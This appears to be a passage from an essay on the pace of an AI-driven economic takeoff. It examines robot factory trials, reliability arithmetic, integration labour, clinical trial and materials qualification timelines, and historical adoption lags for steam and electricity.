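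Mercedes-Benz has moved at a similar pace. By March 2025 it was testing Apollo, a humanoid made by the Texas company Apptronik, on transport tasks at its Berlin site (Autocar, *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars*, 2025). In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new AI model for controlling robots. Apollo robots running the model had picked metal brackets from bins on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved performance and that the gain largely held on the real line. The move from test site to production line took 20 months, although the additional training took only a few weeks.

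#### Driverless taxis

Google began its self-driving project in 2009, four years after the DARPA race that Jones uses as a precedent. In 2015, a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads. The company, by then called Waymo, started a paid service near Phoenix in 2018, mostly with safety drivers. It opened a fully driverless service to the public there in 2020, eleven years after the project began.

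Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 a year later, 200,000 by February 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. Rides doubled about every five months at first, but the latest doubling took a year. Each new city needs local testing, depots, chargers, support staff and, in some states, permits. Any mistake can also affect the whole fleet. In October 2023 a taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

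Long operational testing delayed the start of the boom but did not prevent 40-fold growth in under three years once it began. Sceptics can cite the eleven years before the boom as evidence about when growth will start, and proponents can cite the boom itself as evidence about how fast it will be.

### What a 96% success rate means

If a job takes ten steps in a row and each succeeds 96% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of the time. To finish the whole job 96% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.6% of the time. The Mercedes result could be the success rate for one step or for the whole job, depending on whether Google counted single brackets or whole containers. Google did not disclose which it counted, the number of trials or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96 of 100 trials succeeded, the true rate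 could plausibly lie anywhere between 90% and 98%.

Several recent trials have reported rates in this range. *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid linked to the factory's production software moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, reported a 98% success rate for humanoids in assembly, according to *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* (All About Industries). The table shows how many failures each rate implies in 480 attempts, the number the Siemens robot would make in an eight-hour shift at that pace. The robots did different jobs, so the table does not rank them.

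| Trial | Reported success rate | Failures in 480 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, moving containers | above 90% | fewer than 48 |
| Mercedes-Benz, sorting brackets | 96% | about 19 |
| Xiaomi, assembly | 98% | about 10 |

The harm a robot's failure does depends on the work around it. Suppose a line of ten stations should finish a car every minute, each station fails on 4% of cars, and each failure stops the line for two minutes. The stops add an average of 0.8 minutes per car, which cuts output by 44%. A robot with the same failure rate could still be very useful away from the line. At 60 moves an hour, it would need help 2.4 times an hour. If helping took two minutes each time, one attendant could look after up to 12 robots, or perhaps eight allowing for failures that overlap.

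The software consultant O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that factories care much less about how many skills a robot has than about whether it can run thousands of cycles in a row without an unhandled error. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 cycles without a failure. At 99.99%, the chance is 90%.

Robots can complete long tasks more reliably if they retry failed steps. Suppose each step succeeds 96% of the time. If the robot notices each failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.84% of the time and ten in a row succeed 98% of the time. But some failures have a lasting cause, such as a bent bracket or glare on the camera, so the retry fails too. If half of failures are like this, ten steps in a row succeed only 81% of the time. Making failures easy to notice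 and undo is a large part of the integrator's work, and it can help more than a better robot would.

### Could managers instruct robots like new workers?

Many proponents of fast takeoff expect general-purpose AI to remove most integration work. A manager would explain the job to the robot as they would to a new employee, and the robot would work out the rest. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot, as they can already operate almost any software.

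Recent tests support this idea. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid. Each model learned a task much as a new worker would, practising it five times in different rooms. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every episode of fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

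Progress has also sped up. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time, across five benchmarks, rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. It also finds that the leading system's odds of beating an older rival have doubled every five weeks since September. Those odds compare systems with each other, so they can rise quickly while the best system still fails at most hard tasks.

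Specialised models are improving too. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in tests, the new Google model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0% on both tasks for its predecessor.

#### What AI would remove

Programming is the integration task most clearly disappearing. A person can now guide a robot through a task a few hundred times by remote control, and a model learns it from the recordings. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* had designed tasks that seemed to require a sense of force, such as inserting a key, and robots did them using only cameras. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose and handled the right object 90% of the time without task-specific training, compared with 30% for conventional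 control software.

Cost and speed are still obstacles when a large model controls the robot directly. In one set of real-robot tests, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. If the recent trend holds for a year, Playground projects a success rate of nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 per success. A worker paid $30 an hour costs $1.50 for three minutes, so the robot would still cost eight times as much as a person working at the same speed. Running costs could fall much further if the model wrote a control program once and a cheap computer ran it thousands of times. That approach suits factories, where the same job repeats every minute.

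AI could also reduce the time spent on process studies, layouts, simulations, safety paperwork and software links to other machines. Coding agents should be good at writing those links, although someone still has to stop the production line to test them.

#### What would remain

Hands and tools remain a weak point. In the simulated humanoid test, nine models put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got all the laundry into a washing machine. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 comparison in which four leading language models followed instructions and judged positions better than dedicated robot software, but did worse at pouring, opening doors and stocking shelves. When the testers withheld a description of the gripper, the models had to work out how to position it by trial and error. Withholding feedback on how far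 each movement had missed raised the average task time from about 33 minutes to 58.

Using AI models to control robots requires another form of integration work. Anthropic reports that its models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand. Someone has to build that controller, choose the cameras and describe the hardware. They can then reuse the work on every robot of the same type, whereas a custom gripper often suits only one product.

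Even if an AI understands instructions perfectly, its robot still needs safety engineering, including a tested way to stop. An emergency stop protects people around a fixed arm because the arm becomes fairly harmless once its motors stop, but a legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. Standards bodies are still writing rules for machines that have to balance, and both the Siemens robot and BMW's AEON use wheels.

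One manufacturer in *The State of Industrial Robotics* said more generally that easier programming may not shorten integration at all, especially in industries such as car making that depend on robustness. Most of the time may go to other steps. Suppose a hypothetical project takes 30 weeks: three for the process study, five for design, ten for making the tooling, five for building and programming the cell (three of them for programming), two for installation and five for ramp-up. If AI made programming instant and halved the time for the study and design, the project would still take 23 weeks.

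To save much more time, the robot would have to work without custom tooling, which would cut another ten weeks from the timetable and leave 13. This is the best argument for humanoids with good hands, and it is why the failures with dishes and laundry matter to a car maker. Most of the remaining time would go to building, installation and ramp-up, and ramp-up would get shorter only as robots became more reliable.

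Copying also saves time. An integrator who has made one good cell can reproduce its gripper, layout and software for the next hundred at much lower cost, as Amazon did with its warehouses. An automated economy that built many identical factories would do most of the engineering only once. But a takeoff would have to start from existing workplaces, whose variety makes them much harder to automate.

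The labour needed to integrate robots could vary widely. If a $30,000 robot needs $60,000 of other spending, half of it on engineers at $100 an hour, each robot takes 300 hours to integrate. Installing 10 million a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030, would then take about 1.7 million people, at least 14 times as many as they expect to work in the factories that make the robots. If each robot instead took one day to instruct, as a new worker in a simple job might, 44,000 people would be enough.

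## How long does it take to test and qualify a new product?

Acceptance tests for a new robot cell usually take weeks. A new medicine, or a new alloy for a nuclear reactor, can take more than ten years to test, because doctors and engineers need to know how it behaves over years of use or in thousands of people.

After design, a new product goes through about five steps. Chemists or engineers make a sample (synthesis) and measure whether it has the properties they wanted. They then learn to make it in quantity (scale-up) and validate it, which industry usually calls qualification. Finally, a regulator or customer approves it. Any of these steps can go wrong. The antibiotic oritavancin began development in 1996 and won European approval only in 2015. One possible reason, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, is that the maker had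 to change its manufacturing process several times.

Part of the time needed to test and qualify a product depends on physical and biological processes. Cells divide at their own rate, a trial of a year-long treatment takes at least a year, and hot metal under load stretches slowly over tens of thousands of hours. The rest of the time is spent finding patients, signing contracts, waiting for a free laboratory, and writing and reviewing applications. Money, staff and better AI can shorten all of these.

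### Ten years of clinical trials

Medicines go through three phases of human trials and then a review by a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table gives the FDA's description of a typical trial, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the average time successful drugs spent in each stage between 2011 and 2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

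| Stage | What it tests | People | Length of one trial | Average time in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | First signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | Benefit over the alternative, safety at scale | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 3.3 years |
| Review | The full evidence | – | – | 1.3 years |

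A Phase I trial usually lasts months, yet the average successful drug spent more than two years in that phase. Some drugs need several trials in one phase, but much of the time passes between trials, while companies study results, decide whether to continue and prepare hospitals for the next trial.

AI has not yet shortened total clinical development time for drugs. The median was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The yearly median depends partly on which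 drugs finish that year, so one bad year does not prove a trend. Still, most of the delay added in 2025 was of a kind that better organisation could reduce.

Regulators can speed up the development of some drugs. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* compares treatments for rare diseases approved in the United States between 2020 and 2023. Those in the FDA's programmes for faster development took 7.2 years from first trial to application, and the others took 8.2. The programmes may account for only part of the one-year difference, because the FDA admits drugs that already look promising.

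### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is a good test of what faster design achieves. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that the company had a candidate ready for animal testing about 18 months after choosing the target, compared with the usual three to five years. Human trials began in 2022, about 30 months after the company chose the target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*.

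In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. That is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. The Phase III trial began dosing patients in September 2026 and will treat about 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals for a year each. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. On that schedule, the decisive result will come about ten years after the target was chosen. Designing the drug took 18 months of that time, so instant design would have shortened the process by about 15%.

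The Phase III trial alone will take 37 months. The last patient to join needs 12 months of treatment, and most of the other two years or so is for recruitment. Adding hospitals could speed up recruitment, but lung scarring is uncommon and other companies are competing for the same patients.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. Takeda bought it from the American company Nimbus, which had used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The protein zasocitinib blocks was already a known target, and Nimbus's research president rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Keiper, Nimbus's chief executive, writes that the programme was already one of the company's two most advanced in 2017. In one large trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on an approved rival. Nimbus identified the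 compound in 2020, and the FDA plans to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). On that schedule, getting from compound to decision will have taken about seven years, even though doctors could see within four months of treatment whether the drug worked.

#### Do these drugs fail less often?

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* summarises an analysis in which AI-discovered molecules succeeded in about 80 to 90% of Phase I trials, compared with 40 to 65% historically. Their Phase II success rate was about 40%, about the same as the historical rate. In a newer comparison limited to small companies, programmes that used AI had a Phase I success rate of 75%, well above that of similar companies, and about the same Phase II rate (Roland 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).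 Too few of the drugs have completed Phase III to compare.

Phase I mostly tests whether people can tolerate and absorb a molecule, which depends on good chemistry. Phase II tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that even the Phase I gain may not come from AI, because most AI programmes work on well-understood targets with familiar chemistry, which carry less risk of safety problems whoever designs the drug.

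The difference between the phases matters because later trials are larger and more expensive. The table follows 100 drugs into human trials. Its success rates are invented, chosen to give the 12% industry approval rate reported in *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL.

| Case | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Approved | Phase II programmes per approval |
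|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 50%, 40% and 60% | 50 | 20 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Phase I success rises to 85% | 85 | 34 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Phase II success rises to 68% instead | 50 | 34 | 20 | 2.5 |

Both improvements produce 20 medicines, but the second requires far fewer Phase II trials. The physician and writer Shaywitz (2026) reports the same conclusion in *AI in Drug R&D*, using a fuller model he built with the chemist Andreas Bender and others. Of the improvements they compared, better odds of clinical success, especially around Phase II, helped most. Yet much AI work focuses on finding molecules, where data are plentiful.

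Individual failures fit this pattern. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's results suggested it would not work. Verge Genomics used AI to work on a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Drugs developed without AI fail at these points too, so the failures are evidence that AI has not solved the biological problems that make drugs fail, rather than that it has made drugs worse.

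### What the Covid-19 vaccines saved

Medicines for infectious diseases approved in the EU took a median of 7.3 years in clinical development, but the Covid-19 vaccines from BioNTech and Pfizer and from Janssen took eight months. Moderna settled the sequence of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took less than 1% of the eleven months from the genome's publication to authorisation, although it depended on many years of earlier research on related viruses.

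Companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps they normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the trial phases under one plan and started the large trial while still following participants from the first. The US government paid several manufacturers to build capacity and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file.

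Pfizer's large trial began on 27 July 2020, and the company applied for authorisation on 20 November, about 17 weeks later. Volunteers needed three weeks between doses, and the FDA wanted two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of them. These two waits took up about 12 of the 17 weeks, so there was little avoidable delay.

The virus also helped. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill to show a difference, and the wait is roughly:

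time = cases needed / (volunteers × infection rate)

In a trial of about 43,000 volunteers, 162 people on placebo and eight on the vaccine developed Covid-19. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long to record as many cases. Most diseases don't spread that fast, and researchers have no similar way to speed up trials for slowly progressing ones such as Alzheimer's.

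Overlapping phases costs money in proportion to the chance that the earlier phase fails. Using the rates in the first row of the table above, suppose a Phase III trial costs $250 million (an invented figure) and a company always starts it before Phase II has finished. The company wastes that money on the 60% of drugs that fail Phase II, which adds about $625 million to the cost of each approved medicine. A much richer economy might pay that to get a good medicine two years sooner. But thousands more patients would receive drugs that do not work, so the objection to overlapping every trial is partly ethical.

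### If design took no time

Suppose a product needs two years to design and eight to test and approve. A company starts ten candidates a year, and 12% succeed.

| Change | Years to first approval | Products approved a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.2 |
| Instant design | 8 | 1.2 |
| Instant design and ten times as many candidates | 8 | 12 |
| The same, with testing time halved | 4 | 12 |

Instant design saves 20% of the time. Starting ten times as many candidates gives ten times as many products, but none of them is ready sooner, and it takes about ten times as many laboratories, trial sites and patients. Once design is instant, only shorter tests can make each product ready sooner.

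The two-year design phase may be too short for medicines. For nine biological drugs developed by American start-ups, the median time from first financing to the first human trial was 5.1 years, out of 13.5 years to approval, according to *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*. But those 5.1 years also include animal tests and making the first batches, so better design would remove only part of that time.

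More drug candidates can still produce a cure for a particular disease sooner. If ten independent drugs each have a 12% chance of success, there is a 72% chance that at least one works in the first round, so researchers are less likely to need to start again. The gain depends on the drugs failing for different reasons. According to Shaywitz, the computer scientist Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, calculates that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. If a target turns out not to matter in the disease, all the drugs aimed at it fail.

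If output doubles every year, it rises 256-fold during eight years of testing, so the product enters a very different economy from the one in which testing began. But an industrial boom can mostly copy products that have already passed their tests. Building another steel mill or solar farm of a known type doesn't require repeating a decade of research, although the operators of each new plant have to show that its output matches the original. Long testing would slow the introduction of new technology much more than the copying of old technology. It therefore matters less to Binder's estimates of growth with existing methods than to forecasts that depend on molecular machines.

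### New crystals and automated laboratories

A predicted material has to be made before anyone can test it for a use. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, describes an AI system called GNoME that proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and rated about 381,000 of them as the most stable, meaning that their atoms would not release energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently, which was good evidence for the method. But the stability calculation gives little information about how to make a compound or whether it would be useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

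Also in 2023, researchers at Berkeley described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixed powders, heated them, identified the products with X-rays and used the results to plan the next attempt. They reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues checked the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found that about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements mix at random instead of sitting in the predicted order. Two elements with similar atoms can look almost the same in an X-ray pattern, so the software had matched its data to the wrong structure.

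Newer laboratories measure faster. A team at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that it could collect at least ten times as much data by continuously changing the mixture in a thin tube and measuring it as it flowed, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which GPT-5 planned more than 36,000 protein-making reactions and Ginkgo's robots ran them, cutting the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Both kinds of experiment suit automation because a reaction takes minutes or hours and an instrument can score the result, but neither shows how a material will behave after ten years of use.

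### Qualifying an alloy or a chip

Idaho National Laboratory and its partners spent 12 years and $15 million qualifying Alloy 617, a heat-resistant alloy made mostly of nickel, for high-temperature nuclear reactors. The 12 years don't include design time, because metallurgists had developed the alloy decades earlier. In 2020 it became the first addition to the relevant engineering code in about 30 years.

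Some qualification tests can run at the same time. American aerospace engineers often need to know, with 95% confidence, a strength that 99% of pieces will exceed. Without assuming how strength varies, they can use the weakest of 299 samples as that value, because the chance that all 299 come from the strongest 99% is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. With enough machines, they could test all 299 in a day. But the samples should come from several separate melts, which adds time.

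Creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, is harder to hurry. Engineers can heat a sample beyond its working temperature to make it fail sooner and convert the result with the Larson–Miller formula:

P = T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the number of hours to failure, and P is about the same at any temperature for a given stress. If a part must last 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, at 900 K, then P is 22,500, and a sample under the same stress should last about 4,800 hours at 950 K and only about 320 hours, or two weeks, at 1,000 K. But the metal may weaken at 1,000 K in ways it never would at 900 K, so engineers usually trust predictions only up to a few times the length of their longest test. If the limit is three times, an 11-year claim still needs almost four years of testing.

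Chip makers can speed up testing much more. A common test runs 77 chips from each of three production lots at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Assuming a typical value for how strongly heat speeds up wear, the chips age about 78 times as fast as they would at 55 °C, so the test stands in for almost nine years of use at that temperature. If none of the 231 chips fails, the maker can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the test. Makers accept this shortcut because they have decades of data on how chips wear out. Engineers still need months of production runs to raise the yield of a new process.

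### Where checking is cheap

Koller argues that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick, accurate and cheap. A programmer can run code within seconds, whereas a drug developer may wait years to learn a patient's outcome. Recent AI results reflect this difference.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, but that takes far less work than checking a long proof by hand.

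Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that researchers adapted for editing genes. In early October nobody yet knew what it did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). To find out, researchers have to make the enzymes, put them into cells and watch what happens.

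Software lies in between. A tester can show that a flaw is real by exploiting it, but a repair must not break programs that depend on the faulty code, and the people who maintain that code have limited time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Unlike the time a cell culture takes to grow, this backlog could shrink quickly if AI wrote and tested reliable repairs.

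### Could better prediction shorten the tests?

Several start-ups now simulate clinical trials. The Danish company BioinvestGPT models virtual patients who match a trial's entry rules and estimates how they would respond to the drug. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and it was right about five of the first six, including the failure of a Novartis drug for a muscle disease, according to KSL. Publishing forecasts in advance is the right way to test such a tool, but six trials are too few to rule out luck, because someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time. If the company kept up the same rate over 30 trials, it would get 25 right, and someone tossing a coin would do that well only about once in 6,000 attempts.

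Regulators still require results from real patients, so a one-month simulation does not shorten a ten-year path to one month. The simulation's main use is to keep drugs that would fail out of expensive trials. In the table of 100 drugs, this would have the same effect as a higher Phase II success rate, producing more medicines for the same money, though each would arrive no sooner.

To shorten a trial, researchers need an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome, such as a protein in the blood that falls years before a patient feels better. But even a plausible measurement may not predict the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo.

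Proving that an early signal predicts a late outcome means following patients until that outcome, usually in more than one trial. Shaywitz, who once worked on such measurements at the drug company Merck, found that even a company's internal decision to act on one took a great deal of evidence, and that regulators ask for far more. Companies have a weak incentive to do this work because rivals can use a validated measurement without having paid for it. However, once a measurement is validated, every later drug for that disease can use it.

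The evidence on how much time this saves is mixed. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA often bases on an early measurement, finish clinical development about three years sooner. But in the comparison of rare-disease drugs, the 19 that received accelerated approval along with other fast-track help took a median of 7.2 years, the same as the 28 that received only the other help.

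Investors disagree about how much AI will help with the rest of drug development. One told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that it would probably help with statistics and regulatory writing but not with the hard work of opening hundreds or thousands of trial sites and enrolling patients. Another expected that better data on cells and populations, together with regulatory reform, would eventually transform the industry.

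FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says that some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that they can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is required. In September the FDA (2026) also opened a pilot programme meant to bring new drugs to their first human trial sooner. These savings come before Phase I, so they don't shorten the ten years of clinical development.

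## What do steam, electricity and computers show about delays?

A general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that changes how they work, takes a long time to have its full effect. Economic historians have measured this delay for steam power, electricity and computers, and people who expect a slow AI takeoff often cite their results.

Those delays had four main causes. Engineers had to improve the technology, suppliers had to build enough of it, firms had to reorganise work around it, and owners kept using old equipment that was still profitable. Building and reorganising are conversion steps, but improvement is not, because it comes before anyone has a design worth building in quantity. Keeping old equipment is not one either, because it is a decision about cost that the owner can reverse at any time.

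### Steam needed a better engine

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam contributed most to British productivity growth in 1850–70, a lag of about 80 years.

Crafts added up two effects for each kind of steam equipment, the growth in the amount per worker and the gains in its efficiency. For example, the horsepower per worker of stationary engines, which drove mills and mine pumps, grew by 5.2% a year between 1850 and 1870. These engines earned about 1.2% of national income, so the extra horsepower added 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker (5.2% × 1.2%). Cheaper steam power also saved about 1.2% of national income over the 20 years, which added another 0.06 points a year. The table gives Crafts's results in percentage points a year.

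| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Building more steam engines in 1800 would have done little for Britain, because they cost too much to run. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds by the mid-1800s and 2 pounds by the early 1900s, but they required strong, reliable boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. In a Lancashire mill, a horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. Water wheels supplied as much power as steam engines as late as 1830.

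Ships had a similar problem, since every tonne of coal on board took the place of cargo. In 1870 a steamship could cover its costs on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s better engines and cheap steel hulls had made it possible to do so on voyages to the Far East.

Railways show that Victorian Britain could build quickly once it had a design worth building. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. About 7,000 miles of track were open by the early 1850s, and by 1855 railway capital equalled 30% of annual national output. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, but railways added only 0.16 percentage points a year to economic growth in that period because they produced about 1% of national output.

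Crafts's totals leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river for power. Crafts thinks these gains were larger after 1850, so including them would probably make the late peak more pronounced.

### How factories went from shafts to wires

Electricity had its main effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. It reached factories in a usable form fairly early, unlike steam, so it is a better test of how long reorganisation takes.

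*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories distributed power before electrification. A steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop a whole room. According to History News Network, owners built these factories with many floors around the central engine.

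Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and the first factory motor probably began running a year later. At first manufacturers replaced only the engine. When a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, switched to hydroelectric power in the 1890s, it put the motors in the basement, near the steam engines they replaced. One motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill kept its shafts and belts, so most of the friction remained.

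In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. This arrangement, called group drive, let a foreman shut down one workshop while the others kept running. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so it saved less than 1% of the total.

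The larger gain came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. But it let managers place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Overhead cranes could use the space where the belts had been, rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a firm could add a department without stopping the rest of the plant. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so his figures may be optimistic.

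Unit drive also changed factory buildings. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried heavy shafts, and factories without a central engine did not need to be tall. New plants could spread over a single storey, with materials entering at one end and products leaving at the other. The economist Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, David pointed out that only 3% of American homes used electric lighting in 1900, two decades after the light bulb.

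### What held electricity back

Devine gives the total power available to drive factory machinery and the share that electric motors supplied. The rest of the total came from other types of drive still in use, mostly steam.

| Year | Electric share | Electric capacity (million horsepower) | Other capacity (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | under 0.5 | over 9.3 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
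| 1919 | about 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

The capacity of non-electric drive in factories grew by almost half between 1899 and 1909, stopped growing in the next decade and shrank by about a third in the 1920s. If old equipment had been the main obstacle to electrification, factories would have chosen electric drive for nearly all their additional capacity from the start. Old equipment therefore explains the later part of the transition better than the beginning. The figures somewhat exaggerate electricity's late gains, because unit drive needs much more motor capacity for the same work.

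In the early years, manufacturers lacked suitable machines. Toolmakers had always built lathes and drills to be driven by a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Manufacturers also had trouble getting power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. Alternating current then let utilities send power over long distances, and steam turbines made large power stations cheap. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased electricity. Both obstacles were ordinary conversion steps, since other industries had to build machines and power stations before a manufacturer could use them.

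Learning how to use unit drive took even longer. Engineers argued about it at technical meetings in 1895, 1901 and 1904, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses. Productivity rose sharply as unit drive spread. Between 1919 and 1929 American manufacturers increased their output by 64% with about 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work. Electricity was not the only cause, since manufacturers improved their methods in other ways too, and 1919 was an unusual year just after a war.

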